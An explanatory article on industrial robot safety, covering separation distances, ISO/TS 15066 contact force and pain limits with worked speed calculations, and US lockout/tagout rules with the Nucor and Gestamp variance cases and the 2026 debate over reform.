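The required distance depends heavily on how fast the designer assumes people move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), an experiment with people reaching into a small workspace, uses a maximum human speed of 0.8 metres per second, half the usual walking speed. With a robot speed of 0.3 metres per second and short reaction and stopping times, the required distance is about 0.35 metres. At a human speed of 1.6 metres per second, it would be about 0.53 metres. The shorter distance may be reasonable for somebody already standing at a table, but it would not protect somebody walking up to the table.

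Conditions in the factory change the other inputs. A heavier load or worn brakes make the robot take longer to stop, and dirt on a sensor makes its measurements less certain. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) calculates an example in which a robot needs a gap of 1.90 metres under nominal conditions, so a gap of 2 metres leaves 10 centimetres to spare. With more cautious values for the day's conditions, the same 2-metre gap is 0.86 metres too short. The paper suggests comparing measurements taken in operation with a validated range for each input, including its uncertainty, instead of treating the measurements as exact.

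A designer can also study where people go. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) proposes a method that records operators' positions over time and calculates a protective field size that balances the robot's speed against the required distance. Somebody has to review the proposed size in the risk assessment before the settings change. This seems right, because a record of where operators usually stand contains little about the rare times when one goes elsewhere.

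### The dynamic distance in ISO 13855

The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 has a similar calculation for hazards that move. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as meant for mobile applications in which the direction of the person's approach is unknown. It adds a term *SM* for the movement of the hazard to the formula for fixed machines, as Pilz explains:

S = (K × T) + DDS + SM + Z

For a robot that does not speed up during the reaction time, *SM* is *v0* × *T* − (*d*/2) × *tm*², where *v0* is its initial speed, *T* the total response time, *d* its deceleration and *tm* the time it spends braking. The first term is the distance the robot would cover without braking, and the second is the distance braking saves. Pilz gives another term for a robot that is still accelerating.

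With the numbers from the earlier example, *SM* is 1 × 0.4 − (3.33/2) × 0.3² = 0.25 metres, which equals the sum of the 0.1 and 0.15 metres in the other formula. If *DDS* and *Z* add up to the 0.2 metres of margins, the total is again 1.09 metres.

Those margins are small, however. The coarse sensor in the previous section cannot reliably detect an arm, so the reaching distance *DDS* alone was 0.85 metres. With that sensor, the robot would need at least 1.74 metres of separation, and slowing the robot would not reduce the part that comes from the sensor.

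### Tests of separation monitoring

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest recent trial, in which a two-armed robot soldered cables to electric motors on a working production line for 5 hours and 10 minutes without a fence. A laser sensor scanned the surroundings in three dimensions, and a neural network used the data to work out which parts of the space were occupied. The robot slowed down when it detected an object in an outer zone, made a protective stop when the object was in an inner zone, and resumed by itself.

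The robot completed 108 motors, averaging about 172 seconds each. Its cycle without interruptions took 159 seconds, so pauses, slowdowns and material handling added roughly 8 percent. That is a modest delay for a system that lets workers walk up to the robot every 12 to 15 minutes to load and unload it.

The trial provides much less evidence about safety. The 99.4 percent success rate that Kim and colleagues report is for soldering (two of 324 operations failed), not for detecting people. Even if the monitor made no mistakes, five hours is a very short test compared with performance level d, the default for a protective stop, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

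Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, argue that standard systems stop robots more often than necessary because they assume that a person moves at a constant speed. Their controller also uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the robot and the person will get while the robot is stopping. They tested two versions on a real arm against a standard industrial module. The second version strayed 63 percent less from the planned path, on average, than the first, which tended to swerve too far. This figure measures how well the robot keeps working, not how often it fails to stop for somebody.

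Sensors can also mistake the robot for a person. *Efficient Detection of Objects Near a Robot Manipulator via Miniature Time-of-Flight Sensors* (2025) tests small distance sensors mounted on a robot arm, which detect parts of the arm as well as nearby objects. The researchers recorded the sensors' measurements in a grid of arm positions so that the system could subtract the arm from later readings. They then moved the arm to 1,000 random positions with nothing else nearby and counted the false detections. A finer grid reduced these only up to a point, probably because some came from random noise in the measurements.

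Testers have to stage dangerous situations to find out how often a system fails to protect somebody. In a protocol on StandICT.eu, a European website about standardisation, they systematically run through the situations that the risk assessment identified as hazardous and use a high-speed camera to check whether the system prevents a collision.

### Manual mode

A programmer who teaches a robot its positions often has to stand closer than any separation distance would allow. Manual mode therefore relies on low speed and on the programmer's own control of the robot. No part of the robot or its tool may move faster than 250 millimetres per second, which OSHA considers slow enough for a person to avoid. The layout must also leave the programmer enough room to step aside.

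The three-position enabling device stops the robot when the programmer releases or clenches it. Holding it between those positions permits movement, but starting the robot takes a separate command. After clenching the device, the programmer has to let go completely before it can permit movement again. Otherwise the robot could start as the programmer's hand relaxed.

The low speed also shortens the stopping distance. If the robot from the earlier example is moving at 250 millimetres per second when the programmer lets go, it travels about 34 millimetres further. At 1 metre per second, it would travel 250 millimetres. If the programmer takes half a second to react before letting go, the robot travels another 125 millimetres at the low speed and 500 millimetres at the high one.

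Some programming errors show up only at full speed. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 therefore defines an optional high-speed manual mode, only for checking programs, that requires a three-position enabling device, according to Hartmann and colleagues. DGUV's guide to industrial robots says that, to prevent accidental use of high speed, the programmer has to press an extra button to select it, and the selection lapses if the enabling device stays released for more than five minutes. DGUV also warns of a high risk when several robots with overlapping reach run in this mode at once. For wireless control panels, the new edition requires the system to detect a lost signal and to identify clearly which robot the panel controls. Otherwise, a programmer who believed the panel was paired with another robot could set the nearest one moving.

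### Hand guiding

With hand-guided control, a person moves the robot directly while it is in automatic mode. In OSHA's example, a worker guides a robot to grasp a heavy box and place it on a truck. The robot carries the weight but moves only while the worker steers it and keeps a hold-to-run control pressed.

Hand guiding usually begins and ends with a monitored standstill. The robot brings the load to a handover point by itself and stops there with its motors on. The worker walks in, takes hold of the control and guides the load into place. When the worker lets go, the robot returns to a monitored standstill, and it resumes its automatic program only after the worker has left. While guiding the load, the worker has their hands on the machine, so there is no separation distance to maintain. A monitored speed limit and the hold-to-run control have to protect the worker instead.

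## How hard may a robot touch a person?

Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch people while it runs its program, as long as the contact stays within limits for force and pressure. Designers meet these limits by making the arm light, slow or soft, and having it stop when it senses contact. The limits are close to the point where pressure starts to hurt. For example, the force limit for a hand trapped between a gripper and a table is 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms.

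### Transient and quasi-static contact

In a transient contact, the robot strikes a part of the body that is free to recoil, such as a hand in mid-air. In a quasi-static contact, the robot presses the body part against something solid, and the force lasts until the robot releases it. Human tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), ISO/TS 15066 therefore allows twice as much force in a transient contact as in a quasi-static one, and defines a transient contact as shorter than 0.5 seconds. The doubling does not apply to the skull, forehead or face.

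Some contacts could be classed as either transient or quasi-static. Kirschner and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment*, point out that the specification describes quasi-static contact inconsistently. One passage requires only that the body part cannot move away, while another adds that the force must last for an extended time. If a robot squeezes a hand against a table and retracts at once, one assessor could call the contact transient and allow 280 newtons, while another could call it quasi-static and allow only 140.

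### The pain experiments

ISO's pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes how researchers held each volunteer still with aids such as vacuum mattresses and pressed a plunger against the body. The plunger had a square face, 14 millimetres wide, with rounded edges. The force rose by 2 to 5 newtons per second until the volunteer pressed a button to signal that the pressure had become painful. The apparatus recorded the force, the depth of the dent and the distribution of pressure across the plunger. According to DGUV, the team tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metalworkers, at 29 points on the body in three rounds. The tests produced about 9,000 usable measurements, which varied widely from person to person.

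ISO set its pressure limits at the 75th percentile of volunteers' pain thresholds, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022). Three out of four volunteers had therefore felt some pain by the time the pressure reached the limit, so contact within the limits can still hurt.

The evidence for the force limits is weaker. Behrens and colleagues report that the limits come from a survey of earlier literature and that ISO regards them as preliminary.

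Researchers based contact limits on pain rather than injury partly because they know little about where minor injuries begin. Zanella and colleagues explain that injury data come mainly from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which provide a lot of information about fractures but little about bruises. Pain also begins at a lower load than injury, so a limit based on pain should leave a margin before injury occurs. Volunteers can also stop a pain test before they are harmed.

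### The limits

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the force limit for each body region, along with the region's stiffness and effective mass (the mass that takes part in a collision). The table shows some of these values, with the force limits doubled for transient contact.

| Body region | Force limit, quasi-static | Force limit, transient | Stiffness | Effective mass |
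|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | no impact allowed | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 N | 320 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 440 N | 50 N/mm | 75 kg |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 260 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg |

The legs have the mass of a whole person because somebody who is standing cannot pull a leg back from a blow.

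A robot must not strike the head or neck at all, according to a presentation by Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute. The designer therefore has to keep the robot's path away from anywhere a head is likely to be, including where someone bends down to pick up a part.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 left the limits unchanged. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO moved the table into an annex that is formally only guidance, although the binding text refers to it. Integrators must now assess the risk of contact with the head and face separately, and measure forces and pressures on the finished installation.

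### From force to speed

A robot's controller cannot directly set the force of a collision, but it can limit the arm's speed on impact. ISO/TS 15066 converts a force limit into a speed limit with a simple model, which Zanella and colleagues derive step by step. In this model, the robot is a mass *mR* moving at speed *v*, the body part is a mass *mH* at rest, and the tissue between them is a spring of stiffness *k*.

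1. The robot compresses the spring, which slows the robot and pushes the body part away. The force is greatest when both move at the same speed. Because momentum stays constant, that speed is *mR* × *v* / (*mR* + *mH*).
2. At that moment, the two masses together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference is ½*mv*², where *m* = *mR* × *mH* / (*mR* + *mH*) is called the reduced mass.
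3. The missing energy is in the spring. A spring that pushes back with force *F* stores *F*²/(2*k*).
4. Setting the two energies equal and solving for the speed gives the limit:

v = F / √(k × m)

ISO/TS 15066 calculates the robot's effective mass, *mR*, by adding the load it carries to half the mass of its moving parts. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) lists the moving parts of the UR10e, a common collaborative arm, at about 30 kilograms, so *mR* is about 15 kilograms without a load.

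If the arm strikes a free hand, the reduced mass is 15 × 0.6 / 15.6 = 0.577 kilograms, and the speed limit is 280 / √(75,000 × 0.577) = 1.35 metres per second. If it strikes the chest, the reduced mass is 15 × 40 / 55 = 10.9 kilograms, and the speed limit is 280 / √(25,000 × 10.9) = 0.54 metres per second.

The speed limit for contact with the chest is lower than for the hand, even though both have the same force limit and the chest is softer. Softness alone would make the chest's speed limit 1.7 times the hand's, but the torso is also much heavier. A hand is so light that the robot knocks it aside, and only about 4 percent of the robot arm's kinetic energy goes into compressing it. A torso hardly moves, so it absorbs 73 percent.

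A trapped body part cannot move aside at all. In the model, its mass becomes infinite, the reduced mass equals the robot's 15 kilograms, and the lower force limit applies:

| | Free to recoil | Trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | 1.35 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Chest | 0.54 m/s | 0.23 m/s |

When a robot could pin a body part against a surface, its speed limit is lower for the hand than for the chest. An arm working just above a table, where it could pin a hand, has to move at a tenth of the speed that would be acceptable in open space.

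ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for quasi-static contact, in which a body part is trapped, but Zanella and colleagues criticise it for keeping the body part's ordinary mass in the formula. For the hand, this would permit a speed of 0.67 metres per second. According to the model, an arm moving that fast would press on a trapped hand with about 710 newtons, more than twice the limit even for a brief blow. Designers would do better to treat the hand as immovable wherever the robot could trap it.

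### Light arms, padding and torque sensors

By the same formula, halving the arm's effective mass would raise the speed limit for a trapped hand from 0.13 to 0.19 metres per second, but would barely change the limit for a free hand, whose small mass already determines the result. The effective mass also changes with the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. ISO's estimate of half the moving mass is usually cautious, but Zanella and colleagues warn that it is too low in some postures. An arm with more joints than its task requires can do the task in a posture that lowers its effective mass.

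Padding absorbs some of the energy that would otherwise compress tissue. Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions with two collaborative arms and a conventional 255-kilogram robot, with and without a soft protective skin. In brief impacts, the padding alone reduced the force by about 40 percent. They also modelled the padding as a second spring in the speed formula. With 16 millimetres of compressible padding, the calculated speed limit for a UR10e where it could trap a hand doubles to 0.26 metres per second.

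Other designs rely on the control system. A robot with torque sensors in its joints can compare the measured torque with the torque that its own movement requires. Any difference means something is pushing on the arm, and if the difference exceeds a threshold, a safety function stops the robot. On one of the arms that Svarny and colleagues tested, the threshold was 10 newton metres. A force of 20 newtons produces that torque when applied half a metre from the joint, but at 10 centimetres it takes 100 newtons. The conventional robot had no torque sensors and relied on a sensor in its protective skin to detect collisions.

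Stopping on contact comes too late to reduce the force of the first impact. In the spring model, the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact on a free hand and about 22 milliseconds after contact on a trapped one. An arm that needs a few tenths of a second to stop has barely begun to slow down by then. As *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes, stopping on contact mainly reduces the force in the quasi-static phase, when the robot would otherwise keep squeezing. The speed limit therefore has to keep the force of the first impact within bounds.

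### Measuring the contact

Before a robot goes into service, the integrator has to measure how hard it hits. The measuring device simulates a part of the body with a plate on a spring, which is as stiff as that body part, and a rubbery pad on top to imitate soft tissue. The tester fixes the device where the robot could trap somebody and lets the robot run into it at working speed. A sensor records the force, and the tester also has to measure the pressure. ISO published a specification for such tests, ISO/PAS 5672, in 2023.

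Svarny and colleagues represented the back of a hand with a spring that had a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. Their device began recording when the force reached 20 newtons and took 1,000 readings a second for five seconds. The force had to stay below 280 newtons during the first half second and below 140 newtons after that. They mounted the device on a sliding carriage to imitate a hand that can recoil.

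In some of the settings Svarny and colleagues tested, the robot stayed within the force limits at up to four times the speed that ISO's formula allows. The force also depended on the direction of impact, the type of stop and the robot's reaction to the collision, none of which the formula includes. They conclude that on-site measurements are indispensable.

Hartmann and colleagues expect the measurements to raise engineering costs even for simple applications, because integrators need special equipment and enough experience to choose the right test points. They suggest that simulations could identify the critical points first, so that fewer physical tests are needed.

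### A harmless arm with a knife

A force limit protects people only if the force spreads over a large enough area. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 defines a class of small, slow robots that cannot press with more than 50 newtons. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, calculate that over the test's smallest contact area, half a square centimetre, the pressure is at most 100 newtons per square centimetre. They consider this below the pain limits for every body region in the Mainz study.

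If somebody puts a knife with a tip of one square millimetre in the gripper of such a robot, the same 50 newtons produce a pressure of 5,000 newtons per square centimetre, and the knife pierces the skin. The arm is as light, slow and weak as before, and may have passed every test without the knife. Torque sensors would help little, because a sharp blade can cut at a force well below the one that triggers a stop.

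The pain limits do not cover blades, since the researchers in Mainz used a plunger with rounded edges. According to Behrens and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot. They cite earlier work that classes a contact area of 0.5 square centimetres as sharp. The workpiece may also be dangerous, for example if it is a freshly cut metal sheet.

This is why ISO calls only whole applications collaborative. As Hartmann and colleagues explain, an application includes the tool, the workpiece, the program and the supporting machines as well as the arm. For many tools, the designer can reduce the pressure by rounding edges or enlarging and softening surfaces. A knife has to stay sharp, so the designer could cover the blade whenever the arm moves near people, or put the cutting behind a fence.

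### Are the limits right?

DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) calls the 100 volunteers in Mainz a representative group, but Behrens and colleagues got lower results when they later repeated the plunger test with 11 people and a nearly identical set-up. At the 90th percentile, the Mainz pressures were on average almost three times as high as theirs. For the abdomen, the Mainz figure was 335 newtons per square centimetre and theirs was 49.

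Eleven people are too few to settle the matter, but Behrens and colleagues also found an inconsistency in the Mainz results that does not depend on sample size. If at least one square centimetre of the plunger carried the load, a pressure of 335 newtons per square centimetre on the soft abdomen would require a force of around 335 newtons, yet the Mainz team reported 36. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park and colleagues, 2019) covers 90 Korean men tested at 15 points, and its results are much closer to those of Behrens and colleagues.

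In their main study, Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people at 28 points on the body. For impacts, they used a pendulum that struck a little faster each time until the volunteer reported pain. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense their muscles before each blow. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because of the nerves beneath it.

The study proposes a limit of 250 newtons for a blow to the back of the hand, close to ISO's 280. It proposes only 110 for the breastbone, far below ISO's 280 for the chest. With a limit of 110 newtons, the speed limit for the chest in the earlier example would fall from 0.54 to 0.21 metres per second. ISO doubles the force it allows for brief contacts, which seems reasonable on average but too high for the chest.

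DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that the standards committees have the results of this research and will consider them in the next revision. ISO began work on a new standard for the thresholds, ISO 15066-1, in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a page from DIN, the German standards body. ISO's broader draft report on contact with moving machinery, which covers the body only up to the shoulders, went back to its committee in February 2026.

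Other critics consider the limits too strict. *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* (Demaitre, 2016) reports that researchers at Fraunhofer IFF argued that the onset of pain was an unsuitable threshold because it would restrict robots too much. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the load at which pain begins. Because the permitted speed is proportional to the force, a limit based on injury could let robots move up to three times as fast.

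The evidence for such a margin is encouraging but thin. No volunteer in the study by Behrens and colleagues suffered even a slight injury. Han and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, increased the load until volunteers could bear no more. The forces exceeded ISO's limits, yet very few volunteers had even minor bruises. But Behrens and colleagues know of only one study, a pilot, that has looked for the onset of injury in several people. A limit based on injury would also allow contacts that hurt, perhaps many times a shift, and workers might reasonably refuse that.

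Much of the lost productivity comes from the robot's lack of information about possible collisions. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for a light research arm, the Franka Emika Panda. If the controller has information that the robot can only strike a person's chest, arm or hand, and that the person can recoil, the average limit is between about 1.5 and 2.2 metres per second. If it has no information about which body part the robot could strike or whether the person could be trapped, it has to use the limit for a trapped face, which is 0.10 metres per second.

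One remedy is for the robot to slow down only when somebody is close. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes systems that use separation monitoring while the person is far away and switch to force limiting when the person is near. Zanella and colleagues also propose that the robot track which body part is closest, but they acknowledge that the technology is not yet reliable enough for most factories and that many smaller companies prefer simpler systems. Hartmann and colleagues consider separation monitoring or a fence often the better choice for work that requires high speed.

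## Why is a stop command not enough during repairs?

Pressing a button is usually enough to restart a stopped robot. That is acceptable when a worker brings a tray of parts and leaves. But a mechanic replacing a gripper may have both arms inside the machine for an hour, out of sight of the control panel and with some safeguards dismantled. During that hour, a colleague or a fault in the controls might start the machine. US law therefore requires lockout-tagout for repairs, in which workers cut the machine off from its energy sources and lock the switches and valves so that nobody can reconnect it.

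OSHA's 1989 rule *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, 29 CFR 1910.147, applies when people service a machine that could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. Servicing includes setting up, cleaning and clearing jams as well as repairs. The rule covers normal production only if a worker has to bypass a guard or reach into the place where the machine does its work.

### The sequence

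Suppose a mechanic has to replace a worn clamp on the robot that loads the press. The arm runs on electricity and the clamp on compressed air. The rule prescribes the order of the steps:

1. **Prepare.** The mechanic finds out what kinds of energy the machine uses, how much of each there is and how to control it, and tells the operators about the lockout.
2. **Shut down.** The mechanic stops the robot with its normal controls, because an abrupt stop can create hazards of its own.
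3. **Isolate.** The mechanic opens the electrical disconnect switch and closes the valve in the air line.
4. **Lock.** A padlock holds the switch open, and another holds the valve closed.
5. **Release stored energy.** The mechanic lets out the air that remains in the clamp and supports anything that could fall.
6. **Verify.** The mechanic checks that the energy is really gone, normally by pressing the start button, and then returns the controls to "off".
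7. **Work.** If the arm has to move for a test, the mechanic first clears away tools and people, then removes the locks. After the test, the isolation begins again from the start.
8. **Restore.** The mechanic collects the tools, checks that the machine is complete and everybody is clear, removes the locks and tells the operators before anyone starts the robot.

Verification catches failures in the earlier steps. In a row of identical switches, the mechanic may have locked the one for the neighbouring robot, or a contact inside the right switch may have failed to open. Pressing the start button shows whether the motors still have power, but the mechanic needs a pressure gauge to find out whether the clamp still holds compressed air.

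### Energy that stays in the machine

OSHA counts a machine as energized if it is connected to an energy source or still contains stored energy. In the example, closing the valve traps air at full pressure between the valve and the clamp. At 6 bar, the air would push on a piston 100 millimetres across with 0.00785 m² × 600,000 Pa, or about 4,700 newtons. That is the weight of 480 kilograms, and more than thirty times ISO's force limit for a trapped hand. A bent metal sheet might be all that holds the piston back. If the mechanic pulls it out, the clamp closes with full force, even though both energy sources are locked off.

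Opening a vent removes this hazard. But if the air were holding up a heavy tool, venting it would drop the tool on the mechanic unless there was already a block underneath. The rule therefore allows workers to relieve, disconnect or restrain stored energy, depending on the machine. If pressure could build up again, for example through a leaking valve, the mechanic has to keep checking until the job is finished or the danger has passed.

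### One worker, one lock

Each lock must identify the person who applied it, and nobody may use it for anything except locking out machines. It must be strong enough that removing it without the key takes something like bolt cutters. A tag is only a warning label, and OSHA requires employers to teach workers that tags can create a false sense of security. An employer may rely on tags alone if the switch or valve cannot take a lock. If it can take a lock, the employer must show that tags will protect people equally well, for instance because somebody has also removed the valve handle. Since January 1990, newly installed machines have needed isolating devices that accept a lock.

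If five people repair a machine with only the foreman's lock on it, their safety depends on the foreman remembering all five. If each person adds their own lock, the machine stays off until all five have removed their locks, even if the foreman miscounts. On a large machine with many switches, the crew can instead lock each switch once and put the keys in a box. Each worker then puts a personal lock on the box and removes it when they stop working on the machine.

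Normally only the worker who applied a lock may remove it. If that worker has gone home with the key, the employer may have the lock removed, but only under a procedure it has prepared and trained people to follow. The employer must verify that the worker is not on the site and make all reasonable efforts to contact them. It must also make sure the worker knows the lock was removed before they resume work there. Otherwise the worker might come back the next morning and reach into a machine they believed was still locked.

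### Why a button does not count

OSHA defines an energy-isolating device as a mechanical device that physically prevents the transmission or release of energy, such as a circuit breaker, disconnect switch, valve or block. The definition excludes push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices, so an emergency stop button does not count.

Pressing a stop button changes a signal that passes through wires, and often a program, to a relay or motor drive. The power supply stays live up to that relay or drive, so the motor stays still only as long as everything in the chain works. Electrical Contractor's *Changing Gears* lists component failure, program errors, magnetic interference, electrical surges, and improper use or maintenance as possible causes of failure. An open disconnect switch prevents these faults from starting the motor because it physically breaks the circuit.

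A padlock on the stop button would keep people from releasing it, but a relay further along could still fail and let current through. Verification is also less useful, because pressing "start" shows only that the controls are holding the machine still at that moment, and a component could fail ten minutes later. Sometimes the control circuit itself needs repair, and the mechanic would be taking apart the circuit that keeps the machine stopped.

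### The exception for minor servicing

Locking out a machine for every small adjustment would make some production work unworkable. The rule therefore exempts minor servicing during normal production if the task is routine, repetitive and integral to production. An operator who adjusts a cutting tool several times an hour may qualify, but the mechanic replacing the clamp does not.

The operator still needs effective protection. According to OSHA's online explanation, *Relationship of 1910.147, The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout) Standard*, this can come from special tools that keep hands away, interlocked guards or a local disconnect. A control switch is also acceptable if the person doing the work has exclusive control of it, so OSHA already accepts control circuits for some short tasks. The dispute is about jobs that fall just outside the exception.

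### The trapped key at Nucor Steel

Nucor Steel Connecticut made steel rod and reinforcing bar by squeezing hot steel through grooved rolls. The water that cooled the rolls left rust in the unused grooves, and workers removed it with hand grinders while the rolls were stopped. The disconnect switches for the rolls were in a motor control room where an arc flash, an explosive electrical discharge, could injure anyone inside. The company let only qualified electricians enter, so the workers who removed the rust could neither lock the switches themselves nor check that somebody else had.

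In September 2014 the company asked for a variance, which is permission to protect workers in a different way than the rule prescribes. OSHA's *Nucor Steel Connecticut Incorporated; Grant of a Permanent Variance* (2016) describes the system the company proposed. An operator at the control station on the mill floor presses the emergency stop, turns a special key in a rotary switch to "off" and pulls it out. Safety relays then keep the rolls from moving until the key is back in the switch, and a green light shows that it is safe to work.

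Two lock boxes give the grinders control of this key. The operator puts it in the first box, which has two locks, and keeps the key to only one of them. The key to the other lock goes into a second box on the mill floor, and each grinder puts a personal lock on that box. The operator needs the special key to restart the rolls, and can't get it out of the first box until every grinder has removed their lock from the second. Before the grinding begins, the crew leader presses the start button to check that the rolls stay still, and the grinders confirm this for themselves.

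The relays are control-circuit devices, so this was not lockout under the rule. OSHA assessed whether the system as a whole protected people as well as lockout would. OSHA's *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2019), a request for information from industry, sets out the tests:

- **Personal control.** The grinders' own locks determined when the rolls could restart. The locks also showed who was still at work.
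- **Verification.** The grinders could not see a gap in the conductors, but they could try to start the rolls.
- **Internal faults.** OSHA concluded that a welded relay contact or an error in a safety relay would not cause a critical failure without alerting the workers. Several relays monitored the system, and in a failure it went to a safe state.
- **Attempts to bypass.** OSHA considered the system as resistant to bypassing as full lockout. The company had pointed out that the key was available only from the manufacturer, at considerable cost.

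The last test concerned a colleague in a hurry or an operator who misunderstands the situation. A key that is hard to obtain is a reasonable obstacle to both, but like a padlock on a disconnect switch, it would not keep out a determined saboteur.

OSHA granted the variance in April 2016 only for the grinding. If anybody did other maintenance on the rolls at the same time, the whole crew had to use full lockout. The variance did not cover Nucor's other plants. The company had to inspect the system every day, test it every quarter and report any injury from the grinding within eight hours. These conditions suggest that OSHA trusted the relays only as long as the company kept checking them.

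The variance ended in August 2023. According to OSHA's *Nucor Steel Connecticut Incorporated; Revocation of Permanent Variance* (2023), the company asked OSHA to revoke it because nobody did the grinding any more. The revocation is therefore not evidence that the system failed, but seven years of one task at one plant could not have shown that such systems are safe in general.

### A laser cell with the door locked open

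In a second case, *Gestamp West Virginia* (2021), OSHA allowed a simpler arrangement at a car parts factory that trims metal with a laser inside a closed cell. At the end of each shift, workers spend about 15 minutes sweeping up the scraps inside. They could have cut the power, but the laser takes between half an hour and several hours to restart. The company argued that lockout would also add risks. Workers would need portable lamps with extension cords, which could cause falls and shocks, and the main disconnects were not built for frequent switching, which made an arc flash more likely.

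An interlock on the cell door already disabled the laser and all movement while the door was open. The company added a sliding bar that keeps the door from closing, and everyone who enters puts a personal lock on the bar and takes the key inside. Before entering, the workers check the control screen for an error message and press the activation button to confirm that nothing moves. After sweeping, the crew leader comes out last and removes the last lock.

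At both plants, the workers did without a physical break in the power conductors but kept two other parts of lockout, the personal lock and trying to start the machine to check that it stays off. An ordinary interlocked door provides neither, so a colleague could close it and restart the machine with somebody still inside.

### From a request for information to a planned rule

In its 2019 request, OSHA asked when control circuits could replace isolation more generally. It wrote that technical advances since 1989 might have made control circuits at least as safe as isolating devices in some circumstances, and that the Nucor case might be a basis for amending the rule. OSHA believed that companies typically used control circuits for tasks, such as setting up a machine, that went beyond minor servicing but did not require extensive disassembly or entry into places that are hard to leave quickly.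 It also asked whether mobile and collaborative robots created new risks that the rule should address.

The industry standard had changed by then. OSHA had based the 1989 rule largely on ANSI's 1982 lockout standard, now called ANSI/ASSP Z244.1. The 2016 edition kept lockout as the primary method but allowed alternatives if the employer first justified them and documented a risk assessment. The 2024 edition put alternative methods on the same level as lockout and added cybersecurity, according to 3E's *LOTO 4.0*, a news report that cites the American Society of Safety Professionals, the body behind the standard. But a new ANSI standard does not automatically create a federal obligation, as Kopf points out in *Regulatory Updates in 2027* (2026), and it does not release anyone from the 1989 rule.

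In its July 2026 agenda, the US government announced that OSHA would propose a new lockout/tagout rule by November. The entry, reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November*, classes the plan as deregulatory. According to the entry, the current rule conflicts with computer-based controls and "significantly and unjustifiably" impedes innovation. Its sections on risks, costs and alternatives were still "under development". OSHA had apparently not published the proposal by early December 2026, so it is not yet known which devices it would accept, or for which tasks.

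### Would workers be safer?

Industry's best argument is that people are more likely to use a quick safeguard. Melissa Peters, a lawyer who used to work for California's safety agency, told a congressional subcommittee in May 2026 that the lockout rule was "frozen in 1989 technology". According to 3E, Peters believes laser scanners, trapped keys and monitored stops can often make a machine safe faster and more reliably than a worker following a list of steps. She also argued that many serious incidents happen during work that falls between full lockout and normal production, when workers feel pressure to finish a short task without shutting everything down.

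As a rough calculation, suppose workers enter a machine 1,000 times a year and skip lockout one time in twenty, or 50 times a year. A safety control at performance level d has less than one chance in a million per hour of failing dangerously, or less than 0.4 percent over 4,000 operating hours. If workers used that control every time, with their own locks on it, they would probably be better protected than by lockout they sometimes skip. But the result depends on how often they skip it, and the evidence for that is indirect. Safety+Health reports that lockout-tagout was OSHA's fourth most cited standard in fiscal 2025, which suggests that many employers do not follow it properly. Those employers might not maintain a more complicated system any better.

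Lawyers for industry also argue that the present rule no longer matches practice. Keller and Heckman's *Why Did OSHA Propose to Remove the Principle of Unexpected Energization* estimates that employers already rely on control circuits instead of lockout for tens of thousands of machines, such as die cutters and injection moulding machines. The legal basis for this rests partly on the word "unexpected", because a federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that employers did not need lockout if they could show that automated systems eliminated any unexpected start. OSHA later proposed removing this principle, and the law firm opposed the change. The firm considers individual variances an unworkable alternative, and the long waits for interim orders support this view. Nucor waited more than 14 months for one that let it use the trapped key instead of lockout, and the car parts factory waited two years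 for its own.

The argument for keeping physical isolation is that much can go wrong between a command and a motor, including misunderstandings. Adele Abrams, a lawyer and safety professional who has handled hundreds of workplace deaths, described to 3E a near-fatal accident with a computer-based lockout system. A contractor and the company that hired it misunderstood each other about the shutdown procedure. When a crew switched off a computer, equipment the workers thought was isolated came back on while an electrician was still working on it. A personal lock on an open disconnect switch would have kept the electrician safe whatever the crew had understood.

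Abrams nevertheless wants OSHA to revise the rule, and thinks employers should not need a variance to use well-established technology. The standard that industry prefers also requires a risk assessment before anyone replaces lockout, so the two sides disagree mainly about who should judge whether an alternative is good enough. Under a variance, OSHA examines the system before an employer can use it in place of lockout. If the new rule left that judgement to employers, an inspector might not see a badly designed system until after an accident.

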